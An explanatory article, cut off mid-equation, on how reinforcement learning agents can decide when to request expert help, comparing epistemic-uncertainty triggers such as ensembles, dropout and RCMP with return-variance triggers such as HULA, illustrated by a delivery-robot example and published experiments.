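# When a learning agent should ask for human help: epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as triggers

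## An agent that asks for help, and two reasons to be unsure

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. Its designers can give it an expert to consult, ideally a human, though most experiments use a program as a stand-in. They can also let the agent decide when to ask. One common method is to track the agent's uncertainty and have it ask when that uncertainty is high.

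Uncertainty has two sources, though. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and more data of the right kind reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment or in the agent's observation of it, and no amount of data removes it. An agent can have a lot of one and very little of the other, and it is far from obvious that both are good reasons to interrupt a human.

### A delivery robot

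Suppose a robot carries parcels between university buildings. At each time step, it is in a *state* (its location, camera image and battery level) and picks an *action*, such as driving forward, turning or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a numerical *reward*. The designers might set this at +10 for delivering a parcel, −20 for tipping over and 0 otherwise. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

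What they add up to, from a given state to the end of the task, is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a delivery reward of r₂₀ = 10 contributes 10 × 0.99²⁰, or about 8.2, to the return.

The same robot with the same policy can start from the same spot on two mornings and end with different returns. The *value function* therefore gives an average: the return to expect from a state under the current policy. A close relative, the Q-function Q(s, a), gives the return to expect after taking action a in state s. An agent with an accurate Q-function can simply take the action with the highest Q-value, as Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, explain. Early in training the Q-function is inaccurate, so the agent also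 takes a random action now and then to find out what it is missing. A standard algorithm, Q-learning, corrects its guesses a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the old guess moves toward the new evidence, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′.

Two states can have the same value, or average return, but differ in how much the return varies. For example, both could have a value of 5, with the first returning 5 every time and the second returning 10 on five runs out of six and −20 on the other. Their values are equal, but they differ in *return variance*, which measures how widely the return is spread when the agent follows its own policy.

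### When to ask

The robot now has a radio link to an expert. At each step it either follows its own policy or makes a *request*, in which case the expert supplies the action and the robot carries it out. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) writes this decision as a function that takes the current observation and the intended action and returns 1 for asking or 0 for carrying on. The rule that determines the output is the *trigger*, which usually compares an estimate of uncertainty with a *threshold*.

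*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulty of deciding how often a robot should ask for help. If it asks too rarely, it makes mistakes, but asking too often overloads the expert and defeats the purpose of having a mostly autonomous robot. When requests carry no penalty and the expert is good, the robot can trivially solve the problem by asking every time. Singi and colleagues ran into this with a comparison agent that could call a perfect expert as one of its ordinary actions. They had to penalize each call to stop the agent from learning to call every time.

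Other researchers cap the number of requests with a *budget*. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets it at 10,000 steps, about 0.3% of the steps in a training session. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, count everything in human time instead. A demonstration takes up somebody's time, and so does a failure, because somebody has to go and rescue the robot. If a demonstration takes one minute and a rescue takes ten, asking pays as soon as it lowers the chance of failure by more than ten percentage points. (Their robot makes this choice once per episode, meaning once per attempt at the task, and not at every step.)

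The human could also watch the agent and take control when something looks wrong. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared this arrangement with one in which the agent asks for help, using Pac-Man as the task and a fully trained program as the expert. Under the best of the watching rules, the expert stepped in whenever the moment was important and the learner was about to choose a different move from the expert's. After 200 games of training with the expert, learners under this rule averaged about 3,056 points, against 2,688 under the next best rule. But the expert had to look at about 72,400 states, compared with about 6,400 under the most demanding of the agent-initiated rules.

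So a watcher picks better moments, at least if the watcher already plays well, but uses about eleven times as much attention. A program can inspect 72,400 states without tiring, but Amir and colleagues think it may be unrealistic to expect the same of a person. Abouelazm and colleagues add that a human supervisor cannot fully see what the agent intends, and may interrupt a recovery already under way. If the agent asks for help itself, the expert doesn't have to watch, but then nobody is watching when the agent misjudges its own uncertainty.

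### Asking while learning, asking on the job

Help during training gets the robot through the present step and gives it an experience to learn from. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020), the agent carries out the suggested action, observes the reward and the next state, and updates its estimates exactly as it would after an action it chose itself. Torrey and Taylor liken advice to "a particularly lucky form of exploration". Abouelazm and colleagues store the expert's actions and the agent's in one shared memory, so that the agent can learn from the same piece of advice many times.

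If this works, the agent needs less help as it learns. In *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?*, Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) gave a small Q-learning agent the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks and let it ask for help from a program that could always supply the best move. The agent asked whenever the value of its best action was below a preset number. At first it always asked, because it had learned nothing yet. After about ten games it began to solve the puzzle by itself, though rather clumsily at first.

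But more help is not always better for learning. In another version of the experiment, the expert played every second move, whether or not the agent asked for help. The agent then took 3,000 games to reach the optimal solution, compared with 1,000 for an agent that had no help. Bennetot and colleagues attribute the delay to the expert's good moves, which kept the agent away from states it needed to explore.

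Once deployed, an agent usually doesn't learn from the help it receives. The agent of Singi and colleagues trains without the expert, and its policy stays fixed after deployment, so each request yields only one good action. A difficult situation that triggers a request today will trigger one tomorrow, and there is no reason to expect the expert's workload to fall.

### The corridor and the ice

Suppose the university opens a new wing, and a delivery takes the robot into an unfamiliar corridor. Its Q-values for turning left or right there are guesses carried over from other places. A few days of driving in the new wing would replace them with estimates based on experience. The robot's uncertainty is epistemic, which Da Silva and colleagues define as stemming from a lack of information about the environment.

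Elsewhere on the route there is a crossing that ices over in winter. The robot has crossed the ice a thousand times and slipped on fifty of them. Its estimate of the slip rate, 5%, has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Another 3,000 crossings would halve that error and leave the slip rate where it was. The robot knows this crossing about as well as anyone could, and still cannot tell whether the next attempt will go well. That is aleatoric uncertainty. (On the first frosty morning the crossing had both kinds, since the robot had never been on ice before.)

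*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment of possibly biased coins, in which the agent chooses a coin, tosses it and sees the result. Uncertainty about a coin's bias is epistemic, and tossing the coin reduces it. Someone who knew the bias exactly would still be uncertain about the next toss, and that remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

For a self-driving car, Abouelazm and colleagues give the examples of an uncommon road layout (epistemic) and a junction where something blocks the view (aleatoric). No amount of driving experience will reveal whether a car is coming from behind the obstruction, so the matter is random for the agent, but a person standing on the corner can see. Some aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the agent's viewpoint, and an expert with a better view can remove it. Even an expert cannot foresee the slip on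 the ice, though.

Asking for help in the corridor seems worthwhile because somebody who knows the building has the information that the robot lacks. If the robot is still learning, the answer also makes another request less likely. Da Silva and colleagues reason that where epistemic uncertainty is low, the agent's estimate has nearly settled, so it can save its requests for somewhere else. But an unfamiliar place may be harmless, and if the new corridor is wide, empty and straight, the robot could do without the expert. Amir and colleagues saw a similar problem in Pac-Man, where learners that asked in unfamiliar states often missed the states that mattered.

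Researchers disagree about whether the robot should ask for help on the ice. One objection is that the robot has nothing left to learn there, and a human at a joystick would send the wheels the same command. Da Silva and colleagues built a test world with similar spots, where an agent next to a hole has a 25% chance of falling in, whatever it does. Advice is wasted once the agent is there, though advice given one step earlier might steer it around the spot.

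Singi and colleagues take the opposite view. A state with high return variance is one from which the agent, acting alone, might do very well or very badly, and they posit that these are the best states in which to ask. This view has some merit, because a policy that maximises the average return will accept a 5% chance of a fall whenever the short cut is worth it on average, while a person might prefer to send the robot the long way round. Their "slippery world" test does not settle the matter, though, because it assumes that the expert's moves never slip. The agent's move goes as intended with probability 0.45 and otherwise in a random direction, so asking on slippery ground is bound to help. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a real expert would slip less than the agent.

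Abouelazm and colleagues have their agent ask for help when *either* uncertainty is high. They reason that an agent should be cautious when its view of a junction is blocked, even if it has seen many junctions like it.

### From similar values to measured uncertainty

The first agents that asked for help did not separate the two kinds. The early rule, which Amir and colleagues trace to Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, works on the Q-values of a single state. The agent takes the gap between its best and its worst action,

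I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

and asks when the gap is smaller than a threshold. If all the actions look about equally good, the thinking goes, the agent has no idea which one to take.

This can work well in the new corridor, where a robot whose Q-values all start at zero has a gap of zero and asks for help. But suppose it comes to an open square where the left and right paths reach the door equally fast. After long training the values might be 6.0 and 5.9, so the gap is still tiny and the robot asks every time it comes by, although either path would do. As Amir and colleagues point out, a small gap can mean either that the robot hasn't learned which action is better or that the choice matters little. The rule also misses the danger on the ice, because Q-values are averages and the gap between two averages doesn't show how much the outcomes vary.

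Torrey and Taylor instead applied the same formula to the Q-function of a fully trained expert, where a large gap means that a wrong move would greatly reduce the expected reward, and had the expert give advice in those states. Their work helped to establish *action advising*, in which a learner receives suggestions for single actions under a budget. The budget was mainly for the learner's sake, because Torrey and Taylor hoped that trained agents would one day teach people to play computer games, and human pupils have limited patience. Amir and colleagues focused instead on the burden on the teacher, as most later work has done.

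They also tried both readings of the gap on the same Pac-Man learner. One version sought the expert's attention when the gap was below 30, and the other when it was above 50. In both, the expert then decided whether to give advice. Asking on large gaps roughly matched the best watching rule and needed the expert's attention in about 64,700 states, down from 72,400. Asking on small gaps, as the early rule does, did worse than asking at random. But one wrong turn can be fatal in Pac-Man, and Amir and colleagues expect rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity to do better where the agent can undo its mistakes.

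Agents in a neighbouring field, interactive imitation learning, also ask for help, but they receive no reward and only try to copy the expert. They therefore have no return whose variance could trigger a request, and their uncertainty is about what the expert would do. By 2007 Chernova and Veloso had an agent that asked for a demonstration when it was unsure of its action. One of its measures of uncertainty was the distance to the nearest familiar state. Rigter and colleagues describe later variants. In one, the policy is a classifier that sorts states by the action they call for, and the agent asks when a state is close to the border between two actions. In another, the policy is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, and the agent asks when the variance is too high. All of these rules, like the early Q-learning one, depend on a threshold that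 someone must tune by hand.

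## Asking because the agent lacks knowledge

A Q-value of 0.4 can be based on a thousand deliveries or on none, and the agent can't tell which from the value alone. Most later researchers therefore have the agent estimate each value several times, in slightly different ways, and treat disagreement between the estimates as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

### Why the estimates disagree

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a Q-value for every action. Its weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the agent's experience. Suppose the delivery robot has five of these networks, an *ensemble*, each with different starting weights and its own random sample of the robot's records. The old route appears thousands of times in every sample, so training pushes all five networks towards nearly the same values there. No sample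 contains the new wing, so each network's values there depend on its starting weights and on patterns learned elsewhere, and the five networks can disagree.

The five networks make similar predictions for the ice because each one learns the average return, and a thousand crossings, including those where the robot slips, are enough to estimate that average well. So the robot will ask for help in the corridor but cross the ice without asking.

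Five full networks take a lot of computing. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) proposed a design that needs less, in which a single network splits near its end into several *heads*, each with its own set of Q-values. They wanted to improve exploration and had no expert to consult. To train the heads on different data, they gave each stored experience a mask, a row of zeros and ones that marks which heads may train on it, as *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) explains.

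Surprisingly, performance in Atari games hardly changed when Osband and colleagues varied the share of experience that the masks let each head use, and they eventually let all ten heads train on everything. The heads still differed, probably because they started with different weights and each learned from its own predictions of future reward, which can make a small initial difference grow.

### Five estimates and a threshold

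Say the designers have rescaled the robot's rewards so that values lie between −1 and 1. In the new corridor, the five estimates for turning left are

0.9, 0.1, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7.

Their mean is 0.4. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 5 = 0.16

With a threshold of 0.11, the robot asks for help. At a junction on the old route, the estimates might be 0.42, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.39. The mean is again 0.4, but the variance is only 0.0002, so the robot drives on without asking.

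A state usually offers several actions, so the agent needs one number for all of them. Da Silva and colleagues take the variance across the h heads for each action and average over the set of actions A:

μ(s) = (1/|A|) Σₐ Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Qₕ(s, a)]

Averaging the variances can hide sharp disagreement among the networks about a single action. If the robot's variances are 0.16 for turning left and 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02 for its other three actions, then μ is 0.06 and the robot doesn't ask.

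### One network in place of many

*Monte Carlo dropout* produces a range of answers from a single network. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units on every pass, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. The Monte Carlo version continues this after training. The agent runs the same state through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and computes the variance of the outputs. The variance is lower in states like those the agent trained on, because the network was trained to give the right answer there with units missing, and higher in other states.

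The spread of a network's predictions under dropout is at best a loose measure of how much the agent has learned. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread stays the same if someone copies the whole data set and trains the network on the copies too. Suppose one robot has slipped once in 20 crossings of the ice, and a second has slipped fifty times in 1,000. If they have no other data, the second robot's records could be the first's repeated fifty times. The second robot knows the slip rate far better, but dropout would give both the same uncertainty. Osband and colleagues concede that their proof is "somewhat contrived", since real data never repeat so neatly.

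A small test in *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) also favours ensembles. The researchers fitted a wavy curve to eight data points and compared each method's uncertainty with that of a Gaussian process, which they treated as the standard. Ten plain networks matched the Gaussian process more closely than one dropout network did, and needed only 300 passes through the data, compared with the dropout network's 2,400. But the researchers judged the match by eye, and the curve had one input and no noise.

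### RCMP, step by step

The best-known agent of this kind is Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice, or RCMP, by Da Silva and colleagues. Its network has five heads, and at every step of training it does the following:

1. The agent observes the state s and computes μ(s).
2. If μ(s) is above the threshold and some of the budget remains, the agent asks, and carries out the action that the expert suggests. Otherwise it acts on its own policy, with the usual random exploration.
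3. The agent observes the reward r and the next state s′, and adjusts each head i to reduce its own error, (r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a))².

When the agent acts alone, it uses the average of the heads. Advice only changes which experiences the agent collects, and the third step doesn't train it to copy the expert. It can therefore abandon advice that turns out badly and, in principle, outperform the expert. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, which had used uncertainty to time requests two years earlier, does add a training term that pulls the agent towards the expert's choices.

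Da Silva and colleagues first checked how many heads they needed. With only two, the average uncertainty fell during training but occasionally jumped when the agent met something new. With a hundred, it fell smoothly, but there were many more weights to train. They settled on five.

Their first test was Gridworld, described earlier, where reaching the goal earns +1 and falling into a hole earns -1. The expert, a program with the optimal policy, could give advice for at most 700 steps over 1,000 episodes. Once the agent's uncertainty crossed 0.11, the expert kept control until the end of the episode, so one request could use up many of those steps. The researchers compared RCMP with an agent that received advice at random moments, one that received no advice, and one under importance advising, Torrey and Taylor's large-gap rule, which needs a trained program to watch every step.

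The RCMP agent asked for advice often at first, then stopped well before the budget ran out. It did better than agents given random advice or no advice, and the agent without advice had still not caught up after 1,000 episodes. According to the paper's abstract, RCMP also beat importance advising, but in Gridworld the two tied. RCMP did have the advantage there of using less advice and not needing anyone to watch the agent.

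In the video game Pong, the agent learned from screen images, and the expert was a trained program that could win a game 21–0. The agent was an actor-critic, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another part, the critic, estimates the value of the state. The critic had the five heads, so μ was the variance of their five value estimates. This time RCMP beat all three alternatives and used less advice than the two that also received it, though its advantage over learning alone appeared only after about a million steps.

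These results are encouraging but not very strong. The Pong experiment had 20 repetitions, and the published curves show 60% confidence intervals, which are narrower than those usually reported. The saving in advice also comes partly from the experiment's design, because neither random nor importance advising had a rule for stopping once the learner was competent, so both would always use their whole advice budget. No human took part either. The advice came from a program that plays perfect Pong, which answers the thousandth request as well as the first, and a long burst of requests at the start doesn't affect it.

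### Doubt in imitation learning

An agent that only imitates an expert can also use disagreement about which action to take. The standard method, DAgger, lets the learner (the "novice") act some of the time, records what the expert would have done in each state, and retrains the novice on everything collected so far. The novice learns to recover from its own mistakes, but it has to make them first, which is a problem on a real robot.

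One remedy, from a method called SafeDAgger, is to let the novice act only when its action is close to the expert's. Menda and colleagues add a second condition. With a novice made of several networks, average action ā and variance σ², the novice may act only if

‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

They call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. The argument for the doubt rule is that experts keep away from danger, so the novice's data contain few dangerous states, and a state that looks unfamiliar is more likely to be close to a dangerous one. An earlier version of the method, *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017), measured the novice's confidence with dropout.

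They tested this on a pendulum that the controller has to balance upright, with a mathematical control law as the expert. For a fair comparison, they set both thresholds so that each rule let the novice act in the same share of all possible states. Those states lay around the recorded data under the doubt rule but were scattered under the discrepancy rule, because far from the data the novice's action sometimes matched the expert's by chance. In a second run with fixed thresholds, the doubt rule had no failures in 30 repetitions of six rounds, where a failure meant leaving the region from which the expert could still recover. The discrepancy rule had failures at both settings they tried, and its novices learned more slowly.

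The result held in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose expert was a trained program. For the same loss in the joint score of novice and expert, the doubt rule produced better novices. Using both rules together always gave the best joint score, because the novice acted least. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses this combination as the baseline to improve on.

EnsembleDAgger protects the robot but does little to reduce the expert's workload. The discrepancy rule cannot be applied until the expert has given an action, and the training data require the expert's action at every step anyway. Only the doubt rule could be used to decide when to ask an expert who is not giving actions continuously.

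Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about danger also has a gap. Some tasks force the expert to pass close to danger repeatedly, through what they call bottleneck states. The novice becomes familiar with these states, but they remain dangerous. The icy crossing is one example, and after a thousand crossings the doubt rule would no longer restrict how the novice crosses.

### Reusing old advice

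A DQN needs many updates before a piece of advice changes its behaviour, so an agent can easily ask about nearly the same state twice. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by training a second network, with dropout, on the advice collected so far to predict what the expert would say. If this network's outputs for a new state vary little between dropout passes, its uncertainty is low and the state probably resembles one the expert has already dealt with, so the agent can follow the prediction without asking.

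Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined this with a trigger like RCMP's. Their agent measures uncertainty in both its own Q-values and its model of the expert. While the budget lasts, it asks whenever its Q-value uncertainty is among the top 30% of recent values. After that, in a shrinking proportion of episodes, it follows the model of the expert in states where that model's uncertainty is low, and otherwise it acts alone.

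To measure the agent's own uncertainty, they added dropout to a separate copy of the network that chooses the actions. They trained the copy on the same data and ran it 100 times per state. They didn't use dropout in the original network because the extra noise could harm learning.

The experts were again trained programs. The table gives the average score over all of training in five Atari games, each with ten runs. "Early" means using the entire budget at the start, and AIR is an earlier reuse method that uses the uncertainty of the expert model to determine both when to ask and when to reuse.

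| Game | No advice | Early | Random | Own uncertainty, no reuse | AIR | Own uncertainty with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 770 | 819 | 833 | 820 | 832 | 822 |
| Freeway | 20.4 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Pong | −7.1 | −3.6 | −4.2 | −4.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Q*bert | 1,463 | 780 | 1,232 | 874 | 1,163 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 2,382 | 3,740 | 2,762 | 3,739 | 4,006 | 4,047 |

Reusing advice clearly helped in Pong and Freeway. The uncertainty trigger has less support. Without reuse, it did about as well as using the advice budget at the start, and with reuse it did about as well as AIR. Sahir and colleagues had expected it to beat AIR and acknowledge that it didn't. In Q*bert, the agent without advice had the best average, although the two agents with reuse overtook it by the end of training.

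This counts against the idea that uncertainty picks out especially useful moments for learning. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation* suggests that early advice is so hard to beat because good experiences at the very start stabilize the network's later learning. An agent that has finished training can't benefit in this way, so the comparison is weak evidence about asking for help after deployment.

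### Nuttall's comparison

Da Silva and colleagues used heads and Sahir and colleagues used dropout, but neither group tested whether the choice mattered. In *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, Nuttall (2022) tested the methods in the same RCMP-style agent on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), driving an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Each agent could ask a trained program for advice up to 2,000 times, and each result is an average over 15 runs.

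With fixed thresholds, dropout had the lowest total score of the three methods on all four tasks. On Cartpole and Acrobot, the ensemble came second to a variance network, which learns how widely outcomes are spread and is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble and the variance network did not differ significantly on the other two tasks. It is not clear why an estimate of randomness should be so good at timing advice for a learner, and Nuttall leaves the question to later work.

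In Cartpole, where a perfect score is 200, the dropout agent used up its 2,000 requests within about 25 episodes, and its uncertainty kept rising even as it mastered the task. The ensemble agent asked only about once in the first 30 episodes, when it knew least. At episode 30 it scored 51, roughly what an agent without advice scored. It then asked some 860 times in the next 20 episodes and about 790 more times between episodes 50 and 100, when it was already scoring 188 or better and could manage alone.

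A likely explanation is that untrained networks tend to output small values, which cannot differ by much. In Cartpole, every step earns a point, so the values grow as the agent improves, and so do the differences between the networks. In Gridworld, the values stay between −1 and 1, and the uncertainty started high and fell, as it should. The same measure of uncertainty can therefore rise as the agent learns, instead of falling, if the rewards are on a different scale.

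Nuttall also tested whether the methods were *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, a 90% interval around a predicted value contains the true outcome 90% of the time. None of the methods was well calibrated for Q-values, and most of their intervals were too narrow. In a simpler exercise, fitting a line to noisy points, the variance network was almost perfectly calibrated and the ensemble was worst. This exercise is a little unfair to the ensemble, because the noise is aleatoric and networks that each predict an average will agree on that average despite the noise. Poor calibration may not matter much for deciding when to ask. On Lunar Lander, the ensemble's calibration error was about a fifth of the variance network's, but the two agents scored about the same.

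### How the estimator fails

In Cartpole, the agent doesn't ask for help because its networks agree without knowledge, but this is a mild case. Osband and colleagues describe a worse one in their 2018 paper. The delivery robot could face it after driving around for a week without delivering a parcel or falling over. Every reward would have been 0, so each network may learn to output 0 for all states, including those in the wing the robot has never entered. The variance there would then be close to zero, and the robot would drive in without asking. Osband and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that random starting weights "will not work in all situations".

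Their remedy is to add to each network a second one, with random weights that training never touches. Member k of the ensemble then predicts

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a),

where training changes fₖ but not the fixed part pₖ. Where the robot has data, fₖ learns to cancel out whatever pₖ adds, and the members agree. In the new wing fₖ has had no occasion to learn this, so the different fixed parts tend to show through and the members disagree. Osband and colleagues designed this for exploration, but an agent that asks for help needs the same thing from its ensemble. It makes accidental agreement less likely without ruling it out, and an agent can still be confidently wrong when its surroundings change after training.

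The opposite failure is disagreement in almost every state. Early in training the agent may know nothing about any state, so the trigger fires at almost every step and doesn't single out the states where advice is most needed. This may not harm learning, since early advice works well, but the person has to deal with one request after another. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an immature agent estimates its own uncertainty poorly, and that its requests cover too few of the states where it needs advice. They train a separate network to describe states by their features, and the agent asks when the current state looks unlike the average of those it has seen. They report large gains over both RCMP and the agent of Sahir and colleagues, although RCMP ran on a different base algorithm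 from the other methods in that comparison.

The computation needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to its size. Menda and colleagues cut theirs from ten networks to five for HalfCheetah to save time, though they knew a larger ensemble measures doubt more accurately. Using several heads on one shared network takes far less computation. Bootstrapped DQN, with ten heads, ran only about 20% slower than an ordinary DQN. But heads that share most of their layers also share most of those layers' errors, and are less diverse than separate networks would be.

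## Asking because outcomes are random

After a thousand crossings of the ice, the delivery robot's five networks agree on the average return, so a robot that asks only when they disagree will cross without asking. To ask for help there, it must also estimate how much returns vary around that average. Singi and colleagues built an agent called HULA that learns to estimate this variance while it learns the task. Once deployed, it calls the expert in states where the variance is high, up to a fixed number of calls.

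### The variance, one step at a time

The variance of a random quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. The Q-function already supplies the average return. The agent also needs the average *squared* return, or second moment, M(s, a). Then

Var(s, a) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)².

An agent can learn M from single steps, just as it learns Q. The return G is the next reward plus the discounted return G′ from the next state, so G = r + γG′. Squaring both sides gives

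G² = r² + 2γrG′ + γ²(G′)².

The average of G′ is the next Q-value, Q′, and the average of (G′)² is the next second moment, M′. Taking averages therefore gives

M = r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′.

If an action can lead to several next states, M is the average of the right-hand side over all of them.

Suppose the robot reaches a junction from which the run ends with +10 in 80% of cases and −10 in the other 20%. The average return is 6, the second moment is 100 and the variance is 100 − 36 = 64. One step earlier, the robot loses 1 point for using battery power, so r = −1. With γ = 1 for simplicity, the average return there is Q = −1 + 6 = 5 and the second moment is M = 1 − 12 + 100 = 89. The variance is again 89 − 25 = 64, because the fixed deduction lowers every outcome equally.

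The equations printed by Singi and colleagues mistakenly omit the r in the middle term, as expanding the square shows. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor include it in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which extends a result from Sobel's *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (1982). Without the r, the example would give M = 113 and a variance of 88, wrongly implying that the penalty for using battery power makes the junction more dangerous. The omission may be only a misprint, since the printed equations don't show what the program computed.

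Sobel also gives an example of the kind of gamble that HULA is meant to detect. With γ = 0.5, an agent can leave its current state at once for a return of exactly 3, or it can wait, with a 20% chance at each step of moving to a state worth 20. Waiting has an average return of 3.33 and a variance of 13.9. An agent that maximizes its average return will wait, accepting the higher variance for an extra 0.33, but a person might well choose to leave.

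Training the agent to avoid variance directly is difficult because variance lacks a property that standard methods for improving a policy rely on. If one plan has a higher average return than another from every state, putting the same first step before both cannot make it the worse plan. Sobel showed that this doesn't hold for variance. In his counterexample, two plans have no variance, but when the same random first step precedes both, one has four times the variance of the other. HULA avoids the problem because it still learns a policy for the average return and uses the variance only to decide when to ask.

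The recursion also carries variance back from the state where the randomness occurs to earlier states. With γ = 0.99 and no other randomness on the way, the variance ten steps before the junction is about 52, compared with 64 at the junction. Asking early is useful if the expert can still send the robot another way. But if the only useful advice is which way to turn at the junction, the robot could use up a small budget of questions before it gets there.

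### Estimates below zero

Because the agent estimates M and Q separately, its estimate of the variance, M − Q², can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. If Q has reached 6 while M has only reached 20, the estimated variance is −16. Tamar and colleagues added a constraint to one of their algorithms to keep the estimate positive.

In *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018) showed an estimated variance becoming negative in a chain of four states with random rewards. (The λ-return replaces some of the future rewards with the agent's own estimates, and equals the ordinary return when λ = 1.) All estimates started at zero. When the learning rate for the value was ten times the rate for the second moment, the estimated variance fell well below zero before recovering. When the two rates were equal,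 the problem disappeared.

Their alternative is to learn the variance directly. At each step the agent computes its prediction error, δ = r + γQ′ − Q, and for the ordinary return it moves its variance estimate V towards

δ² + γ²V′.

At the robot's junction, the error is +4 in 80% of cases and −16 in the rest, so the average of δ² is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 256 = 64, as before. In the chain experiment, the direct variance estimate rose smoothly to the correct value even when the value estimate learned ten times as fast as the variance estimate. When the variance estimate learned faster, both methods overshot, but the direct method did so by less.

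A negative estimate is worse than an ordinary inaccuracy because it falls below any sensible threshold, so the agent carries on without asking for help. HULA may produce such estimates because Singi and colleagues stop training when the Q-function converges. The target for M contains Q, so M may not have converged by then.

### HULA on the grids

Singi and colleagues tested HULA in three small grid worlds, with a program as the expert. Two of the grids were slippery, so the agent's moves did not always have the intended result. In the third, the agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid, which was not always enough to determine its position.

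They first checked whether HULA's variance estimates identified the states with the highest true variance. In the "trap world", four of the five states that HULA rated most uncertain were among the true top five. The partially observed grid gave the same result, but in the "shortcut world" only one of the five matched, although six of the top ten did. An agent limited to five calls in the shortcut world would therefore tend to make most of them in the wrong states, at least by HULA's own standard.

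HULA's main baseline was the agent that could call the expert as an ordinary action, at a penalty. In the trap world, the two did about equally well with the same number of calls. In the partially observed grid, HULA did better when the budget was more than two and at most eight calls, and the two did equally well once help was plentiful.

In the shortcut world, HULA had a lower average return than the penalty-trained agent. The penalty-trained agent had learned that help would be available, so it headed for places where it would call the expert. HULA had learned its route alone and avoided uncertain states where it could. The best route for an agent on its own may differ from the best route with an expert on call, and HULA has no way to learn the route that relies on the expert.

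But the penalty-trained agents needed the expert throughout training. Each made about 70,000 calls in the fully observable grids, while HULA made none. If a person took five seconds over each call, answering them all would take about 97 hours. The penalty-trained agents were also hard to adjust. Singi and colleagues tried many penalties but could not get an agent to learn a policy that finished the task in the shortcut world with two calls, whereas HULA can work with a different call budget without retraining.

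These results show that HULA can find many of the states where its own returns vary most. They are much weaker evidence that a person could help in those states, because the experiments assume that asking removes the randomness. The simulated expert's moves never slip on slippery ground, and it sees the whole map in the partially observed grid.

In *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025) adapted HULA to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and counted how many steps of help a simulated robot arm needed to succeed every time. The adapted HULA needed 55.7 steps for lifting objects, compared with 16.9 for their own method, 54.0 compared with 5.4 for stacking cups, and 21.7 compared with 8.0 for opening a drawer. Their method uses an imitation policy that produces each movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, and it asks for help when the noise-removing corrections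 point in conflicting directions or vary widely. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on HULA, suspect the adapted version did badly because it could not make use of rare rewards in recorded data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well return variance works as a trigger for an agent that learns by trial and error.

### Good surprises and bad ones

Variance is also a poor warning of danger because it treats good and bad surprises alike. Suppose the robot waits at a loading dock where it usually gets a return of 5, but one time in ten it collects a large batch of parcels and gets 45. On a ramp beside a canal it usually gets 13, but one time in ten it rolls into the water and gets −27. Both places have an average return of 9 and a variance of 144, so HULA would be equally likely to ask for help in either, even though the large batch of parcels poses no danger.

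To tell the dock from the ramp, the agent has to know more about the possible returns than their average and variance. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates their whole distribution. It replaces the Q-value with a random return Z, which obeys

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(s′, a′),

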